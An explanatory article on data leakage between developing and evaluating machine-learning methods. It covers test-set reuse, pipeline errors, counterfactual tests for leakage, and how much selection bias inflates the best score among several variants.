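# Data leakage between developing a method and evaluating it

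## How a new method is developed and tested

Researchers in machine learning, bioinformatics and other fields that work with data often publish new methods, and they usually back a new method with a score: the share of images it labels correctly, say, or the share of exam questions it answers. The score comes from one particular collection of data, but readers take it as a forecast of how the method will do on other data. Data leakage between development and evaluation occurs when the data behind the score also influenced the design of the method. The forecast then tends to be too high. (Many writers use "data leakage" more narrowly, for test examples that turn up in a model's training data, which is only one of the forms it takes.)

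A method here is a procedure for general use, such as a learning algorithm or an analysis pipeline. Running it on data produces a trained model, which is only one product of the method. A hospital that wants to sort its X-rays may need only a good trained model. But a researcher who publishes a new way of training X-ray classifiers claims that other people who run the procedure on their own X-rays will get good classifiers too.

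Two runs of the same method produce different models with different scores. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) repeated both tuning and training thirty times for each of eight neural network designs on CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small images in ten classes. They varied the random division of the data, the settings they tried and the network's starting values. For each design, accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.2 to 0.3 percentage points across runs. On MNIST-1D, a small artificial dataset of one-dimensional signals, it was 1.8 to 2.5 points. The score of a single trained model is therefore a somewhat noisy measure of the method that produced it.

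Training adjusts a model's internal numbers, called parameters, to fit examples. The developer chooses other settings, called hyperparameters, such as the size of each adjustment (the learning rate) or the number of passes through the data. The developer also decides which checkpoint, or saved state of the model during training, to keep. The developer also makes larger choices about how to clean the data and what kind of network to build.

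Developers rarely get a method right at the first attempt, so they propose a variant, train it, score it, and use the score to decide what to try next, often hundreds of times. Moritz Hardt describes such a loop in his 2025 essay *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, published by the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. For years, model builders searched for promising network designs on CIFAR-10 and then scaled up the winners to ImageNet, a far larger collection of photographs. CIFAR-10 was development data for those designs. The term covers all data whose content or scores influenced a method's design, even if no model ever trained on it.

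### Dividing the data

Researchers usually guard against leakage by setting some data aside for testing. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), by Hardt and Benjamin Recht, traces the practice to the first years of the field. In 1959 Bill Highleyman and Louis Kamentsky at Bell Labs scanned 1,800 handwritten letters and digits from 50 writers. Woody Bledsoe at Sandia Labs trained a recognition system on the data from 40 of the writers and tested it on the other ten, in what may have been the first use of such a split. Because he divided the data by writer, the test measured how well the system read unfamiliar handwriting. The system got about 60% of the characters wrong. Chao Kong Chow then reached an error rate of 41.7% on the same split.

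A team at the Stanford Research Institute later reduced the error to 31.7%. That number is hard to judge on its own. It is much better than random guessing among 36 characters, which would fail 97% of the time, but worse than human readers, who failed on 15.7%. The team also tested a simple existing technique, which gives each new character the label of the most similar character in the training data, and it failed on 47.5%. An existing method used for comparison is called a baseline, and most claims for a new method are that it beats one.

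Bledsoe split the data into two parts, which left no separate set for comparing variants of a method. The standard split now has three parts. Developers fit the parameters on the training set, use the validation set to choose between variants, including different hyperparameters and checkpoints, and report the score on the test set.

A benchmark is a dataset and a scoring rule that many researchers share. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2026) lists four components: a learning problem, a dataset with a fixed split, a metric and a public leaderboard. In MNIST, an early benchmark, the problem is to identify handwritten digits, the split has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images, and the metric is accuracy. Benchmarks for language models usually fix only the questions and the scoring rule, because each company trains its models on its own mixture of data from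 enormous web crawls.

A dataset's source population is the larger set of cases from which its collectors drew it. The target population is the set of cases on which the developers claim that the method works. Populations can easily differ, as the history of MNIST shows. The American standards agency NIST had collected its training digits from two thousand Census Bureau employees and its test digits from five hundred high school students. MNIST's creators mixed the two groups' digits and split them again, so that the training and test images came from the same source population. A postal service that wants to read addresses has a different target population, the handwriting of everyone who posts a letter, and a random sample from these employees and students represents it only roughly.

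### What a test score estimates

The true accuracy, p, of a fixed, trained model is the probability that it correctly handles an item drawn at random from the population. Nobody can observe p directly, but a developer can estimate it by drawing n fresh items, scoring each 1 if the model is right and 0 if it is wrong, and averaging the scores.

If the items are a random sample and played no part in producing the model, each of those ones and zeros has expected value p, and so does their average, which makes it an unbiased estimate of p. Any single test may come out too high or too low, but over many such tests the errors average out to zero. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) emphasises that the model is "fixed". Because it does not depend on the test sample, estimating its accuracy is the ordinary problem of estimating an average. This reasoning fails for the training data because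 the model does depend on them. A program that memorised its training examples would score 100% on them and might do no better than chance on anything new.

A developer can try any number of variants on the validation set, pick the best, and still get an unbiased estimate of its performance by testing it once on fresh data. The estimate becomes biased only if the test items influence which variant is chosen.

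Unbiased does not mean precise. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, a guide to the statistics of language model evaluation, gives the standard error of a right-or-wrong score as

√( p(1 − p) / n ),

with the observed score standing in for the unknown p. Suppose that the true accuracy is 80% and the test has 1,000 items. Then p(1 − p) is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, dividing by 1,000 gives 0.00016, and the square root is about 0.0126, or 1.3 percentage points. About 95% of such tests would land within 1.96 standard errors of the truth, here between 77.5% and 82.5%. Precision improves slowly, because halving the standard error takes four times as many items. In the worst case, a true accuracy of 50%, *Dive into Deep Learning* calculates that a standard error of one point requires 2,500 items, and that 95% confidence of being within one point requires 10,000. Many popular test sets are about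 that large, and a good many papers nonetheless celebrate improvements of a point or less.

Small tests give much less precise scores. The University of Cambridge's course handbook *Dataset splitting* gives the example of a student with 100 test items, on which an existing method scores 68% and the student's own method scores 64%. Each score has a standard error of nearly five points, so the test barely distinguishes the two methods. Miller recommends comparing models question by question on the same test. This is usually more precise than comparing two averages, because models tend to get the same questions wrong and much of that shared variation cancels out.

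The formula can also understate the standard error when a test contains groups of related questions, because it treats the questions as independent draws. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found a standard error of 1.34 points after accounting for the groups, compared with 0.44 from the simple formula.

The standard error above covers only the variation from sampling test items for one trained model. It leaves out the variation between training runs and between datasets, which also matters when evaluating a method. If the claim is that a method works on many kinds of data, the number of datasets matters at least as much as the number of items in each. In *What Remains Without Leaking Test Labels*, Lu and Yan (2026) compared programs for spotting unusual molecules and other networks on nine datasets. They computed their margins of error by resampling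 the nine datasets, because results on a tenth might well have been different.

### Two assumptions behind the forecast

Treating a test score as a forecast of future performance assumes that the test items are independent of the method's design and resemble the cases the developers intend the method for.

These are close to the conditions that Freiesleben and Zezulka set out for inferring a model's expected error from a benchmark score. They require evaluation data that are independent of the model, drawn at random from a single population, and numerous enough. The standard error accounts for the number of items. The other two conditions are more demanding when the claim is about a method. Keeping the test items out of the training data is then not enough, because a developer who keeps whichever variant scores best on those items has let them influence the design, even without training on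 them. The choice of population also matters. Freiesleben and Zezulka argue that their three conditions support generalising to new items from the same source, but that extrapolating to other datasets needs separate evidence.

A test set can be independent of the method or representative of the target population without being both. Suppose a laboratory sets aside a random tenth of one hospital's scans and uses them only once, when the method is finished. The score is a fair forecast for that hospital but a poor guide to performance at a hospital with older scanners and sicker patients. Suppose another laboratory gathers a perfectly representative sample of scans from every hospital in the country, then scores two hundred variants of its method on it and reports the best result. The sample still represents the target population, but it is no longer independent of the method because the laboratory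 used it to choose the variant.

A score can still be useful despite leakage. Freiesleben and Zezulka point out that their conditions for a valid inference are sufficient but not strictly necessary, and that the inference can survive some kinds of dependence between model and test data, with a wider margin of error. So it is reasonable to ask how large the error is likely to be before discarding a result.

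### The textbook rule and common practice

To protect independence, the Cambridge handbook says, "Ideally, the test data should only be used once." *Dive into Deep Learning* shows how quickly this rule becomes hard to follow. In its example, a developer tunes a model on the validation set, tests it once and reports an unbiased result. That night the developer has a better idea and builds a second model, but no longer has a test set for it, because the developer already knows how the first model scored. Strictly, every new idea after a test needs new test data. The book gives more practical advice, which is to consult test sets as rarely as possible and, in a series of contests, to turn each old test set into a validation set.

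Machine learning researchers commonly publish their test sets on the internet, although the advice in statistics, according to Hardt's essay, was to lock them in a vault. More than 15,000 papers report results on CIFAR-10, and that count excludes the evaluations that researchers ran for each paper but did not report.

In some published code, the selection is made on the same split that supplies the reported score. This is partly because the organisers of ImageNet and of GLUE, a set of language tasks, withheld the official test labels, so researchers began using the validation split both for selection and for reporting results. Fregonara and colleagues collected examples. The official ImageNet example for PyTorch, a widely used programming library, scores the validation images after every pass through the training data and keeps the best checkpoint. The code for three well-known image models,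 DeiT, BEiT and MAE, labels the validation split "test" in its output. The developers of the language model RoBERTa kept the checkpoint with the highest validation accuracy and reported results on that same split. Such habits can spread when code is reused. According to Hugging Face's *Scripts*, the documentation of a popular collection of image models, the collection's training script grew out of early versions of the PyTorch example and takes a training folder and a validation folder.

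Lu and Yan looked for the same thing in a narrower field, graph-level anomaly detection, where a program learns from normal graphs (molecules, for instance) and must then flag abnormal ones. For each of its 12 detectors, the shared code of UB-GOLD, the field's benchmark, keeps the checkpoint that scores best on the test labels. UB-GOLD's developers disclosed that they tuned hyperparameters on test scores and called their results upper bounds, but their paper does not mention the checkpoint rule. Of 14 other code bases, eight used test labels to choose checkpoints or hyperparameters and five did not. For the last, Lu and Yan could not tell which results its paper reported. They make no claim about anyone's intentions, or about whether the published numbers came from these parts of the code. The practice does not fit this task well, because people who would use such a detector often have no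 labelled anomalies to help them choose a checkpoint. Researchers who have measured the effect of selecting on the reported data have found effects from about a tenth of a point to several points.

Development and evaluation can overlap even when developers keep a separate validation set. *INFUSER* (2026), a method for training language models to reason better, saves a checkpoint every five training steps, scores each one on 2,000 validation questions, and tests only the best on the final benchmarks. Its developers sampled the validation questions from the benchmarks' own sources, so some may reappear in the final tests. They acknowledge the overlap as a limitation, but argue that any bias applies uniformly because every method they compared used the same questions. This offers some protection against bias in the comparison between methods, but less against bias in the scores themselves.

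## What counts as leakage from development into evaluation

Leakage from development into evaluation occurs when a method's design depends on the data used to score it, meaning that different data might have led the developer to a different design. The design includes everything the developer decides before the final run, including the algorithm, its default settings, the cleaning steps and any ready-made components. The data can influence the design through training, scores, or what the developer knows about the data.

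Lange, Wilcke and colleagues (2025), in *On "confirmatory" methodological research in statistics and related fields*, describe two ways development can leak into evaluation. The more obvious is that a developer runs early experiments on datasets that later appear in the published evaluation. They also think prior knowledge very likely influences developers. Someone who knows a dataset's characteristics, or how earlier methods performed on it, may unintentionally build a method to suit it. *Data Leakage in Notebooks* (2022), a paper on detecting leakage in code, also warns against evaluating on data that people used in any form during development, whether by hand or automatically, directly or indirectly.

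Lange and colleagues surveyed 115 articles from two biostatistics journals and found that 106 evaluated a method proposed in the same article. The same people usually developed and evaluated the method, which gives plenty of opportunity for leakage but doesn't mean that all 106 articles had it.

A developer can have access to the test data without the method depending on them. A developer who looks through the test images, but would have built the same method whatever they showed, has broken a rule but has not biased the score.

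### Overfitting, contamination and pipeline errors

A model overfits when its parameters fit quirks of the training examples, such as a few wrong labels, that do not recur in new data. An independent test reveals overfitting because the model scores worse on it than on the training data. Leakage from development makes the test itself less reliable, even if the developer trains every variant only on the training set.

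Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets* (2025) uses "data leakage" in this narrower sense, for benchmark images in a model's training data. Contamination is a property of the trained model, not necessarily of the method that produced it. If someone runs a sound training recipe on a web crawl that happens to include the test, the model is contaminated, but the recipe would have been the same without the crawl.

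Pipeline errors are mistakes in how an analysis handles its data. Suppose a researcher has 10,000 gene measurements for each of 100 patients, picks the 50 genes that best predict a disease in all 100, and then sets 20 patients aside for testing. Those 20 helped to choose the genes, so the model's score on them will tend to be too high. This fits the classic definition of leakage by Kaufman, Rosset and colleagues in *Leakage in data mining*: the introduction of information about the prediction target that should not be legitimately available. Anyone who reads the code can spot the mistake and correct it by choosing the genes from the training patients alone. Leakage from development is harder to find because the finished code may be flawless, and it usually no longer contains the variants the developer discarded or the scores that led to that decision.

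Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University distinguish eight types of pipeline error in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (2023), the best-known catalogue of such errors.

| Type | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| No test set | The researcher scores the model on its own training data. |
| Preprocessing before the split | A step such as filling in missing values uses training and test data together. |
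| Feature selection before the split | Test cases help to decide which measurements the model uses. |
| Duplicates | Copies of one case end up in both the training set and the test set. |
| Illegitimate features | The model uses a stand-in for the answer, such as a prescription for blood-pressure drugs when predicting high blood pressure. |
| Temporal leakage | The model predicts past events after training on later ones. |
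| Non-independence | The same patients supply training and test samples, although the claim is about new patients. |
| Sampling bias | The test set leaves out part of the population, such as borderline cases of autism. |

In the first four types, the researcher fails to keep the training and test data apart. In the last three, the test set does not come from the population that the scientific claim is about.

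Kapoor and Narayanan's original survey of earlier reviews found 294 affected papers in 17 fields. The latest version, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, last updated in May 2024, lists 648 papers in 30 fields. The proportion of affected papers varies greatly between reviews. A review of legal research found problems in 156 of 171 papers, while a review of neuroimaging found them in 18 of 122. Kapoor and Narayanan regard their count as a lower bound, partly because most reviewers read only the papers and not the code. *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle*, published in their newsletter AI Snake Oil, suggests that the total is a vast underestimate. Because the survey covers research that uses a model's performance to support a scientific claim, and explicitly leaves out research on new methods, it gives little idea of how often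 development leaks into evaluation.

Pipeline errors can overturn a paper's conclusion. Kapoor and Narayanan checked 12 papers on predicting civil wars and found errors in four, which were also the only four to report that complex models beat logistic regression, a decades-old technique. Correcting the errors eliminated the advantage in three papers and reduced it in the fourth from 0.14 to 0.01 in AUC, a measure on which guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

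Some pipeline errors barely affect the measured performance. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (Roth, 2026) compared correct and faulty versions of the same analyses on 2,047 datasets. Rescaling the measurements with statistics from the whole dataset, a standard textbook example of leakage, changed AUC by at most 0.005. Choosing between model configurations by their test scores, as a developer might, raised AUC by 0.040 on average.

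### Two counterfactual tests

Since the finished code rarely reveals leakage from development, it helps to consider what the developer would have done with other data.

One way to check for leakage is to consider whether the method would be different if the test items had been another random sample from the same source. This can be called the redraw test. For example, if the creators of CIFAR-10 had happened to pick 10,000 other test images from the same collection, developers might have ended up with a different network design. If so, the design depends on the particular test images.

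An "other-dataset test" checks whether a method would be different if its developer had worked on another dataset made for the same purpose. For example, a developer who worked with scans from one hospital may have chosen a contrast adjustment that suits that hospital's scanners, and would have chosen a different one at another hospital. Tailoring means fitting a method to features of its development data that the target population lacks.

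A design that fails the redraw test will usually fail the other-dataset test too, since another dataset also contains different items. But a design can fail only the other-dataset test. If the hospital's developer keeps a random tenth of the scans for a single final test, the design passes the redraw test but can still depend on the hospital.

The redraw test adapts an argument about statistical significance by Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*. They distinguish researchers who run many analyses and report the best from researchers who run only one, but would have run a different one if the data had looked different. In their example, a researcher expects Democrats and Republicans to do differently on a mathematics problem depending on whether it concerns health care or the military. An effect that appears only among men would have a plausible explanation, and so would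 one that appears only among women. The researcher can therefore find something with a single test, and every step is reasonable. But the usual error rates do not apply, because the choice of test depended on the data.

The same thing can happen to an honest developer who tries a single variant. Suppose the developer looks at the test images a model got wrong, notices that many are dark, and adds a brightness correction. In another sample, many of those images might have been tilted instead. The correction is sensible, but the method now depends on which images happened to be in the test set.

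Both tests call for judgement when a person made the choice, because nobody can rerun a developer's past work and experience. When a program makes the choice, such as which checkpoint to keep, researchers can repeat it on fresh samples or on other datasets. Almost any method would differ in some detail if its developer had used other data, but the difference inflates the score only if it helps more on the data at hand than on the cases the method is meant for.

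### Splitting inflation into two parts

Let R be the reported score, S the method's expected score on the source population, and T its expected score on the target population. Inflation is R − T. Subtracting S and adding it back gives

R − T = (R − S) + (S − T).

Suppose a method has a reported accuracy of 90% but would average 88% on fresh cases from the same source and 81% on the target population. The inflation is nine points, of which two arise within the source population and seven come from the difference between the two populations.

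If the method passes the redraw test, R − S is ordinary sampling error and averages zero. If the developer chose the method because it did well on these particular items, the average is above zero. A single result cannot show how much of the two points comes from bad practice and how much from luck.

The other-dataset test gives evidence about S − T, but a method can pass it and still do worse on the target population because the cases there are harder. One rough way to distinguish tailoring from difficulty is to compare the method's drop with that of a baseline that other people developed on other data. If the baseline loses five points between source and target and the new method loses seven, tailoring could account for the extra two. The comparison is rough because some methods handle hard cases better than others for reasons unrelated to the data they were developed on.

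The size of S − T also depends on what the developer claims. Apicella, Isgrò and Prevete (2024) point out in *Don't Push the Button!* that the meaning of "unseen data" depends on the goal. A diagnostic model for new patients must be tested on patients absent from the training data. Someone who only wants to sort the documents in one existing database makes no claim about a wider population, so S − T is zero.

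Recht, Roelofs and colleagues made a similar split in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019). They built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, found that existing models did worse on them, and divided each drop into three parts: an "adaptivity gap", which corresponds to R − S for a single trained model; a "distribution gap" between the original source and the new one; and sampling error in the new test set. They saw no clear way to separate the adaptivity and distribution gaps for one model on its own, since they could only imitate the process that had produced the original images. They could have measured the adaptivity gap cleanly if the original creators had split off a second random test set and hidden it for several years, but they knew of no such set. Instead, they compared many models from different years, reasoning that later models had been through more tuning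 on the same images and should show larger adaptivity gaps.

### Benchmarks as psychological tests

Freiesleben and Zezulka reach a similar division through psychology. Psychologists have long distinguished the score on an intelligence test from the conclusions people draw from it, and validity theory is the study of the assumptions that justify those conclusions. Freiesleben and Zezulka treat a benchmark as the same kind of measuring instrument, with models as the test takers, so its scores justify a conclusion only when further assumptions hold. A researcher should therefore state the conclusion, list the conditions it needs, collect evidence for and against each condition, and narrow the conclusion to what the evidence supports.

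They call the step from a benchmark score to expected performance on more cases of the same kind a generalisation inference, and they set three conditions for it. R − S concerns the condition that the evaluation data be independent of the tested model. People violate this condition when they use a test set repeatedly while still designing models. S − T corresponds to extrapolation to other datasets. A further step, from benchmarks to a task in the abstract, such as image classification, raises the question of whether the benchmark's categories and scoring rule capture the task at all.

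One of their case studies shows that an evaluation can be properly independent of development and still support only a limited conclusion. In the Fragile Families Challenge of 2017, researchers submitted 160 models to predict outcomes such as school grades for 15-year-olds. The organisers scored the models on survey data that were not yet public, so the models could not depend on the answers. But the survey concentrated on unmarried parents in large American cities, and the families were on average poorer than the general population. Even without leakage, a claim about teenagers in general would need further evidence.

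On this account, validity is a property of the conclusion, not of the benchmark. Researchers who suspect that a test set is no longer independent can make a weaker claim, such as that one model is better than another, without trusting either model's score.

### How much a choice depends on noise

Russo and Zou (2015), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, give a mathematical version of the idea that leakage comes in degrees. They consider an analyst who could report any of several results and picks one after looking at the data. Each result is a true value plus noise, where the noise is whatever would change in a fresh dataset. They prove that

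|average error of the reported result| ≤ σ √(2I),

where σ measures the noise in each result and I is the mutual information between the results and the choice, a measure of how strongly the choice depends on that noise. If the analyst fixes the choice in advance, I is zero and so is the bias. The more the choice follows the noise, the larger the bias can be.

When the scores alone determine the choice, I equals the entropy of the choice, which measures how much the choice would vary from one fresh dataset to the next. I is therefore close to a numerical form of the redraw test. It is low when an analyst would pick the same result from almost any sample, however many alternatives were available. The bound covers only errors within the source population, so it does not cover tailoring.

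Tailoring has no comparable formula and no obvious starting point. *Explaining the optimistic performance evaluation of newly proposed methods* (2022) found that three of four methods did worse under a new study design. It notes that developing a method means improving it in response to results. This makes it hard to say when further improvement becomes overfitting to the data and measures in use.

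### Hard cases

Some developers see only the total score for each submission, never the test items or the individual mistakes. This limits what they can learn, but a method they choose using these scores can still fail the redraw test. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* describes the process as a closed feedback loop, in which the practitioner's later models depend on the test set through earlier results. According to *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021), a designer who sees only the error rates of earlier models can mount a deliberate attack whose gain grows in proportion to √(i/N), where i is the number of models and N the number of test items. Ordinary developers do not mount such attacks, and the same paper notes that studies of popular benchmarks have found less overfitting than the theory allows.

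A developer who has only read papers about a benchmark is a milder case. The published results come partly from the test items, so the redraw test still applies. Some lessons would hold under any redraw, such as that convolutional networks (which detect the same small patterns across a whole image) beat older techniques on photographs. A lesson based on a difference of 0.2 points might not. The other-dataset test is harder to pass, because the developer also learns from the papers what the benchmark is like. Lange and colleagues count such knowledge as leakage even when the developer does not consciously use it. They also describe leakage between studies, in which researchers form a hypothesis on some datasets and others then test it on the same ones. This can easily happen when researchers share sources, and Lange and colleagues cite a survey of 215 machine learning papers in which 63.9%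 of the studies took datasets from a single repository.

Copying published settings can make a method depend on the test set without its developer knowing. Suppose an earlier team tried five learning rates and published the one with the best CIFAR-10 test score. A second team adopts that learning rate for a new network and runs the test once. With other test images, the first team might have published a different rate, so the second team's method fails the redraw test. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) treats this influence as inevitable, since earlier test results shape later modelling choices and settings. The resulting inflation is probably smaller than for the first team, because some of the first team's luck was specific to its own network and does not carry over. If the baseline uses the same settings, some of the remaining inflation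 may cancel in the comparison.

Dropping an idea after one bad score causes next to no leakage if the result isn't close. If the idea scored 40% where the existing method scores 80%, practically any sample of test items would have led to the same decision. A close call can cause more. Suppose the developer reports the new idea if it scores above 80% on 1,000 items and otherwise reports a fallback, and both have a true accuracy of exactly 80%. The standard error is then about 1.3 points. Half the time the developer keeps the new idea, with a score that is on average 0.8 standard errors too high. The other half of the time the developer reports the fallback, whose score is right on average if it is independent of the first. Overall, the reported score is on average about 0.4 standard errors, or half a point, too high. Russo and Zou's bound for a single two-way choice caps this average error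 at about 1.9 points, whatever the cut-off. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) builds a safeguard on the same principle. Researchers explore one part of their data freely and learn only whether a hypothesis passes or fails on the other part.

The last case is a method that contains a language model, such as a pipeline that uses one to write the analysis code for each new dataset. If the model's training data included the benchmark's questions and answers, this contamination is also leakage into the method, even if the developer never saw the test items. The method depends on those items because the model would have trained on different questions if the benchmark's creators had published different ones. If the training data included only papers about the benchmark, the case is closer to that of the well-read developer.

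The case is different again when the method is a recipe for improving any language model and the contaminated model is only used to demonstrate it. The recipe doesn't have to depend on the test items, and contamination may raise the scores both with and without the recipe. But the developer may be unable to find out what the model was trained on. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 language model benchmarks and found that 42.6% took at least some of their items from existing benchmarks, which makes it more likely that those items were already in the training data.

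## Why the best score among many attempts is too high

Scoring several variants of a method on the same data and reporting the highest result can inflate the score, even if the developer never looks at a test item. The argument has three premises.

1. Each variant's score is its true accuracy plus an error due to chance, and for a variant picked in advance that error averages zero.
2. The developer reports the variant that scores highest, along with that score.
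3. With another sample of test items, a different variant would sometimes have come out on top.

A variant can get the best score because it is accurate or because chance raised its score, and chance tends to have helped the winner more than the rest. The reported score is therefore higher, on average, than the winner's true accuracy. This upward error is called selection bias.

Let B be the variant with the highest true accuracy. The winning score is never lower than B's score, and by the third premise it is sometimes higher. B's score equals its true accuracy on average, so the winning score exceeds B's true accuracy on average. No variant has a higher true accuracy than B, so the winning score also exceeds, on average, the true accuracy of whichever variant won. This proof doesn't assume that the errors are large or independent of each other, or that anyone behaved badly.

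A developer can avoid this upward bias by testing the winning variant again on fresh items and reporting only the new score. Choosing the best score also adds little or no bias when one variant is so far ahead that it would win on practically any sample.

### The best of twenty variants

Suppose a developer scores 20 variants on 1,000 test items. Every variant has a true accuracy of exactly 80%, and their errors are independent. Each score then has a standard error of 1.26 points, and the errors closely follow a bell curve. Let Φ(x) be the probability that one score is less than x standard errors above the truth. The probability that all 20 are is Φ(x) multiplied by itself 20 times, or Φ(x)²⁰. At x = 1.82 this equals one half, so the best score is as likely as not to be more than 1.82 standard errors too high. The average over the whole distribution is

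∫ x d[Φ(x)²⁰] ≈ 1.87 standard errors,

and 1.87 × 1.26 is about 2.4 points. On average the developer will report 82.4% for a method that is right 80% of the time, after a search that improved nothing.

| Variants tried | Average error of the best score, in standard errors | The same in points (80% accuracy, 1,000 items) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.7 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.9 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 2.4 |
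| 100 | 2.51 | 3.2 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 4.1 |

The early attempts add the most inflation, and going from 20 variants to 1,000 less than doubles it. Russo and Zou's bound is somewhat higher than the true inflation. All 20 variants are equally likely to win, so the entropy of the choice is ln 20 and the bound is √(2 ln 20), or 2.45 standard errors. A larger test reduces the inflation. With 100,000 items instead of 1,000, the best score among 20 variants is only about 0.24 points too high.

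Real variants are rarely independent. They all answer the same questions, and if the sample happens to contain many easy ones, every score rises together. This shared luck averages zero and does not help one variant beat another, so only the luck peculiar to each variant feeds the selection. If the scores of any two variants have correlation r, the average inflation for 20 variants becomes

1.87 × √(1 − r) × standard error.

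The correlation depends on how often one variant is right and the other wrong. For two unrelated variants with 80% accuracy, this would happen on 32% of the questions. For two settings of the same network, it might happen on only 3.2%. The correlation r is then 0.9, and the inflation falls from 2.4 points to 0.7.

Real differences between the variants also reduce the inflation. If one of the 20 independent variants has a true accuracy of 85% and the others stay at 80%, the better variant gets the highest score about 98% of the time, and the average inflation is only about 0.1 points. Selection bias is therefore worst when the variants are nearly equal and the choice hardly matters. This is often the case late in a project, after the developer has found the big improvements.

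Most claims for a new method are comparisons, and a slightly inflated score can change the result. Suppose the baseline is exactly as good as the 20 variants, and its developers scored it once. Each of the 21 scores is equally likely to be the highest, so the best variant beats the baseline with probability 20/21, or about 95%. A larger test set makes the typical winning margin smaller but leaves the 95% unchanged. If the errors are independent, the difference would be significant about a fifth of the time in an ordinary test at the 5% level that ignored the search. If the variants closely resemble one another but not the baseline, they behave more like a single attempt, and the 95% falls towards 50%.

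Attempts can share the same design and differ only in their random seed, a number that fixes, among other things, a network's starting values. Fregonara and colleagues cite a sweep by David Picard of up to 10,000 seeds on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Accuracy varied little on average, but Picard could easily find seeds that did much better or worse than usual. Some of a lucky seed's advantage may belong to the trained model and persist on new images. It isn't an advantage of the method, because people who train on their own data can't count on the same luck. Keeping the best of several training runs can therefore inflate the method's score by more than the model's.

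### Does the history of a method matter?

One might object that a method works equally well however its developer found it. Two developers could arrive at identical code, one by reasoning and the other by trying 20 variants, and it seems unfair to trust one of them less.

Philosophers of science have long argued about the same question for theories. In *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction*, Dellsén (2025) says that a hypothesis accommodates data if a scientist designed it to fit them, and predicts data if it fits them without having been designed to. A hypothesis can therefore predict data that were already known. Astronomers knew about the peculiar drift of Mercury's orbit well before Einstein developed general relativity, but many people say that the theory predicted the drift because he seems not to have used it in constructing the theory.

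Dellsén shows that the most extreme position, that only predicted data support a hypothesis, leads to absurd results. Suppose a hypothesis has made several successful predictions, and a scientist modifies it to fit one more observation as well. The new version accommodates all the data, so it would have no support, while the clearly less adequate original would remain well supported. Likewise, a developer who fixed a fault after a test would lose all evidence for the method. A milder position, strong predictivism, is that accommodated data also count as evidence but prediction is intrinsically better. Dellsén considers this unpromising too, because no existing account of evidence gives a role to how a hypothesis came about.

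Most philosophers who see some value in prediction therefore hold a weaker view, that successful prediction is a symptom of some other good quality. Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, identify that quality as avoiding overfitting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* describes their example of two scientists, Penny Predictor and Annie Accommodator. Penny forms her theory from the first part of a dataset and then accurately predicts the rest. Annie forms hers after seeing all the data. If they propose the same theory, how each arrived at it makes no difference. If nobody knows what the theories are or how the scientists built them, Penny's success is evidence that she did not overfit, while Annie's fit provides no such evidence.

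Nor do the histories matter when it is possible to calculate each theory's score on the Akaike Information Criterion, which estimates how well a model will predict new data:

log Pr(data | best-fitting version of the model) − k.

Here k is the number of adjustable parameters. Extra parameters let a model fit the noise more closely, and subtracting k compensates for this. Hitchcock and Sober suggest that accommodation is defective only when it lacks a guard of this kind against overfitting. For a benchmark score, the equivalent of k would depend on how many variants the developer tried and how much they differed. The finished code doesn't include this information, so a reader can correct the score only if the developer recorded and published it.

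What a reader can infer from a method's reported score depends on how the method was chosen, even though the method's merit does not. Suppose the reported score is 82.4% on 1,000 items. If the developer settled on the method in advance and its true accuracy is 80%, it will score 82.4% or higher about 3% of the time, so the report is decent evidence that the true accuracy is above 80%. If the developer kept the best of 20 independent variants, all with a true accuracy of 80%, the winning score will be 82.4% or higher a little under half the time, so the report is very little evidence that the method is better than 80%.

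The case of identical code is harder. If both developers ran it on the same items, there is only one score, and it would be strange to draw two different conclusions from it. The searcher's other 19 scores are also evidence. If they vary around 80% by about as much as chance alone would produce, the winner is probably an 80% method too, and so is the other developer's copy. The developer who reasoned may also have had good grounds for expecting the method to work. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John Maynard Keynes explained the apparent advantage of prediction this way. A theory proposed before the evidence arrives usually has independent reasons in its favour, and those reasons, not the timing, justify more confidence in it. A reader who sees neither the other scores nor the reasons has to rely on what is known about how the developer worked.

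Dellsén also argues that accommodation has an advantage, because a scientist who builds a hypothesis around existing data has had less reason to manipulate those data in its favour. A public benchmark that is older than the method offers similar reassurance, but a private test that the developer assembles after finishing the method does not.

### Selection bias on small datasets

Bioinformatics researchers had reason to worry about selection early on, because their studies often had thousands of gene measurements but only a few dozen patients. With so few patients, researchers can seldom set aside a large test set, so they use cross-validation, in which they train a classifier on most of the cases, test it on the few left out, repeat this until every case has been left out, and average the errors. Many also used cross-validation to choose the classifier's settings, then reported the lowest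 error as the expected error on new patients.

Varma and Simon (2006), in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, measured the bias from reporting the lowest cross-validated error found during tuning. They simulated at least 1,000 datasets of 40 patients, split evenly between two classes, with 6,000 gene measurements unrelated to class. Any classifier would be wrong half the time on new patients, and tests on 20,000 new cases confirmed this. But the lowest cross-validated error averaged 37.8% for one type of classifier, which had a single setting to tune, and 41.7% for another. On more than a fifth of the datasets, the estimate was over 20 points too optimistic. With only 40 cases, the simple formula gives a standard error of about eight points, so chance alone could push the lowest estimate well below the true error. Repeating the whole tuning process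 inside an outer round of cross-validation removed nearly all of the bias.

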